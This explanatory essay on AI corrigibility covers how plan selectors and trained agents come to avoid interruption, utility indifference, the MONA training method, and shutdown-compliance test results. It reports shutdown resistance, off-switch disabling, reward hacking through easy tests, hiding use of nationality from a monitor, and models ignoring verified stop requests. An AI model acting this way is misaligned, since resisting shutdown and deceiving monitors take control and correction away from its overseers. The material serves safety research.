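Suppose an ordinary plan finishes 90 percent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and operators interrupt one run in five. Its overall probability of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The step that avoids interruption wastes some time, so a plan that includes it finishes with probability 0.85. A scorer that predicts both figures correctly ranks plans with this step first, and by the best-of-n formula the selector returns one 63 percent of the time. This happens even if the scorer has no term for shutdown, because it counts an interrupted job as unfinished.

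The ranking reverses if the scorer's model of the world contains no interruptions. Ordinary plans then score 0.90 and avoiding plans 0.85, so the selector returns an avoiding plan only if all 100 drafts are avoiding plans, which practically never happens. The ranking also reverses if the scorer's model includes interruptions but operators interrupt fewer than about 5.6 percent of runs, because the extra step then lowers a plan's score more than avoiding interruption raises it. If the extra step does not lower the score, any chance of interruption is enough for avoiding plans to rank higher.

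### What an interrupted run should score

The obvious fix is to give an interrupted run some credit, c. An ordinary plan then scores 0.72 + 0.2c, which beats 0.85 once c is above 0.65. But if c is above 0.9, a plan that always causes its own interruption scores higher than one aimed at completing the task.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent will give up some utility to prevent shutdown if shutdown is worth too little to it, and to cause shutdown if shutdown is worth too much, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its programmers press the button. The less utility the agent must give up to influence the programmers, the closer the credit has to be to what the agent could have earned without a shutdown, which is 0.9 in this example.

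They then examine a rule called utility indifference, which sets the credit at that level separately for each action. An agent under this rule shuts down when someone presses the button, and until then acts exactly as if nobody will. The agent is therefore much like the scorer with no interruptions in its model, and has no reason to keep the button working. In their example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button.

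The rule can also produce odd behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so by this rule it expects 10.

A selector can learn this fault from its training data. If developers train a scorer on past runs but leave out the interrupted ones, a plan that causes its bad runs to be interrupted will have only good runs on record. A simulator in which the button does nothing avoids this, because pressing it doesn't make the bad outcome go away. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning of this kind might solve the coin problem, but they think the machinery problem is harder.

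### Policies trained under an override

Whether a trained model takes account of interruptions depends on how its training handled them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor may override. In one grid environment, the supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with two of the four algorithms learned to disable the switch, while those trained with the other two left it alone.

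The difference comes from how each algorithm values an action. Evolution strategies tries whole policies and favours those that earn more reward, so every interruption lowers a policy's score. Q-learning adds an action's immediate reward to the value of the best next action, even if the supervisor would block it. With the figures from the job example, evolution strategies would compare 0.72 with 0.85 and disable the switch, while Q-learning would compare 0.90 with 0.85 and leave it enabled. The other two algorithms are versions of Sarsa. One disabled the switch after learning from the next action actually carried out. The other learned from the next action its policy would have chosen and didn't disable the switch.

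An algorithm that ignores overrides can also harm itself. In a second grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. Both results depend on whether an algorithm accounts for changes to its actions, and neither kind distinguishes a supervisor's override from self-inflicted damage.

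In a third test, the supervisor simulated a policy before letting it act on the real task. Evolution strategies earned the most reward, with a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited a fault in the real task. The supervisor consistently caught the Q-learning agent. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable because the overseer can tell from its failures that the reward is faulty.

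Kenton and colleagues redraw the example with a separate variable for the action that takes effect after any override. The agent can't observe an override when it chooses, but its decision rule can still respond to how overrides generally work. They represent this with an arrow between the mechanism for overrides and the decision rule. To test for the arrow, we would change how often the supervisor intervenes, retrain the agent and see whether its policy changes. A policy may leave the switch alone because its training ignored overrides, or because disabling the switch would have lost more reward than it gained. The finished policy's behaviour can look the same in both cases, but in the second, more frequent interruptions during training could produce a policy that disables the switch.

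### An external stop around a resistant model

Now suppose that the model would resist correction, but the program that calls it has an external stop. An operator can stop the loop by pressing a key, after which the program makes no more calls. The model computes only when the program calls it, so once the key has worked, the model's tendency to resist makes no difference.

A stop key doesn't make the system corrigible. Before anyone presses the key, the model's messages may mislead the operator about whether a stop is needed, and its commands may affect the machines that the stop relies on. If the stop breaks, the model has no tendency to report it. Stopping the loop also doesn't correct anything by itself, because the model will have the same weights and tendencies when the operator restarts the program.

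Soares and colleagues call it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a system more intelligent than its makers may get round limits that looked solid to them. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. This is a good reason not to treat an external stop as a solution, but not a reason to leave it out. The stop can still help when developers have misjudged the model, and they can use it without knowing where the goal is.

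### Changing the target

A separate selector makes correction easier if people can read its target and replace it. In the job example, an engineer could change the scorer so that it ranks every avoiding plan last. With 100 drafts, the loop would then almost never return an avoiding plan, even though the model's weights would be unchanged.

*The ground of optimization* calls this property retargetability. Kenton and colleagues call it redirectability, but doubt that it can identify which part of a system is the agent, because changing almost any part changes the system's results. An engineer needs the more specific ability to make a small change with a predictable effect, like the sign change that turns the selected walker round.

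Wentworth has proposed doing the same inside a trained network, an idea known as retargeting the search. If a network has learned a general search process, researchers could write in a new target without changing the rest of the network. They would need to find where the network represents the target, and also find a concept inside the network that matches what they want.

It is uncertain whether networks contain a search that can be redirected by giving it a new target. Much of a chess program's skill is in judging who is winning, which helps little if its new target is to keep as many pawns as possible. A network might also compare only a few plans and rely mostly on coming up with good ones, in which case changing how it compares them would achieve little.

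An external selector has a similar limit when the model has aims of its own. Suppose 99 percent of a model's plans avoid interruption, and the scorer always ranks the other 1 percent first. The loop returns an acceptable plan only 15 percent of the time when it draws 16 plans, and 63 percent when it draws 100. If the scorer also wrongly accepts one in 50 of the plans that avoid interruption, about two-thirds of the plans it approves will still avoid interruption, and drawing more plans won't lower that share.

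The advantage also disappears if developers train the model on the selector's choices. After three rounds of this training, reversing the shop's scorer hardly changed what the shop sent.

### Keeping foresight with the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that keeps some of this control outside the weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

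r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Later rewards often count for less, but training can still strengthen a first step whose only use is to make a later step pay. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges the action without seeing its actual consequences. The model can therefore learn steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

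Disabling an off switch brings no immediate reward but can lead to later rewards, so ordinary training may reinforce it. MONA training reinforces it only if the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the overseer's current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do.

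The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs.

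In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the monitor found almost no mention of nationality, but the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change had no effect.

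The third setting was a grid in which a camera ended each episode once the agent pushed a box into a hole. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice, while MONA agents pushed in only one box.

The approval has to be independent of real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the experimenters used its result as the approval. The decisions then depended on nationality again. A run-time selector that scores plans by their predicted outcomes would presumably create similar pressure, even if the model proposing the plans was trained with MONA.

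MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. It also misses good strategies that overseers can't recognise. AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol baffled top players at first, and training with MONA would probably never have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is a better first step. MONA also doesn't remove aims that a model has from other training. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide limited evidence about long tasks.

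### The same weights in different programs

Tests show how much a model's response to shutdown can depend on the program around it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and checked whether each model stopped. In the main runs, the program let the model check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In other runs, the request was plain text that the model couldn't check. They also planted stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, where the right response was to carry on.

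These are the results on a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped by planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
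| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

With the same weights, Fable 5 went from no failures to failing to stop nearly a quarter of the time. The signature may not explain the whole difference, because the program with the check also gave the models extra instructions and included a reminder of the check in each request.

A corrigible agent should accept correction from the right people, so a high rate of stopping isn't enough. Gemini nearly always stopped for plain requests from its operator, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen stopped for none of the planted requests and ignored almost half of the operator's. A model can't always tell from a message who sent it, but the loop around it can if it includes a program that verifies the sender.

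Some models continued even after confirming the signature. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, only 1.4 percent of responses failed to comply, but in 61 percent of those the model had already confirmed the signature. In some outputs, the stated reason was to finish or submit the work. Biyani and colleagues tested only how models responded to requests they had already received, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have looked fully compliant.

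Changing the instructions can also have a large effect. BlueDot Impact published a small replication of an experiment in which some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown under the original instructions, but complied in all 100 samples when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other goal. With only 100 samples, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The result suggests that the resistance came mainly from the task in the prompt, not from a fixed survival drive in the weights. If so, the resistance is easier to correct, but it could return when a later user gives the model a task without that instruction.
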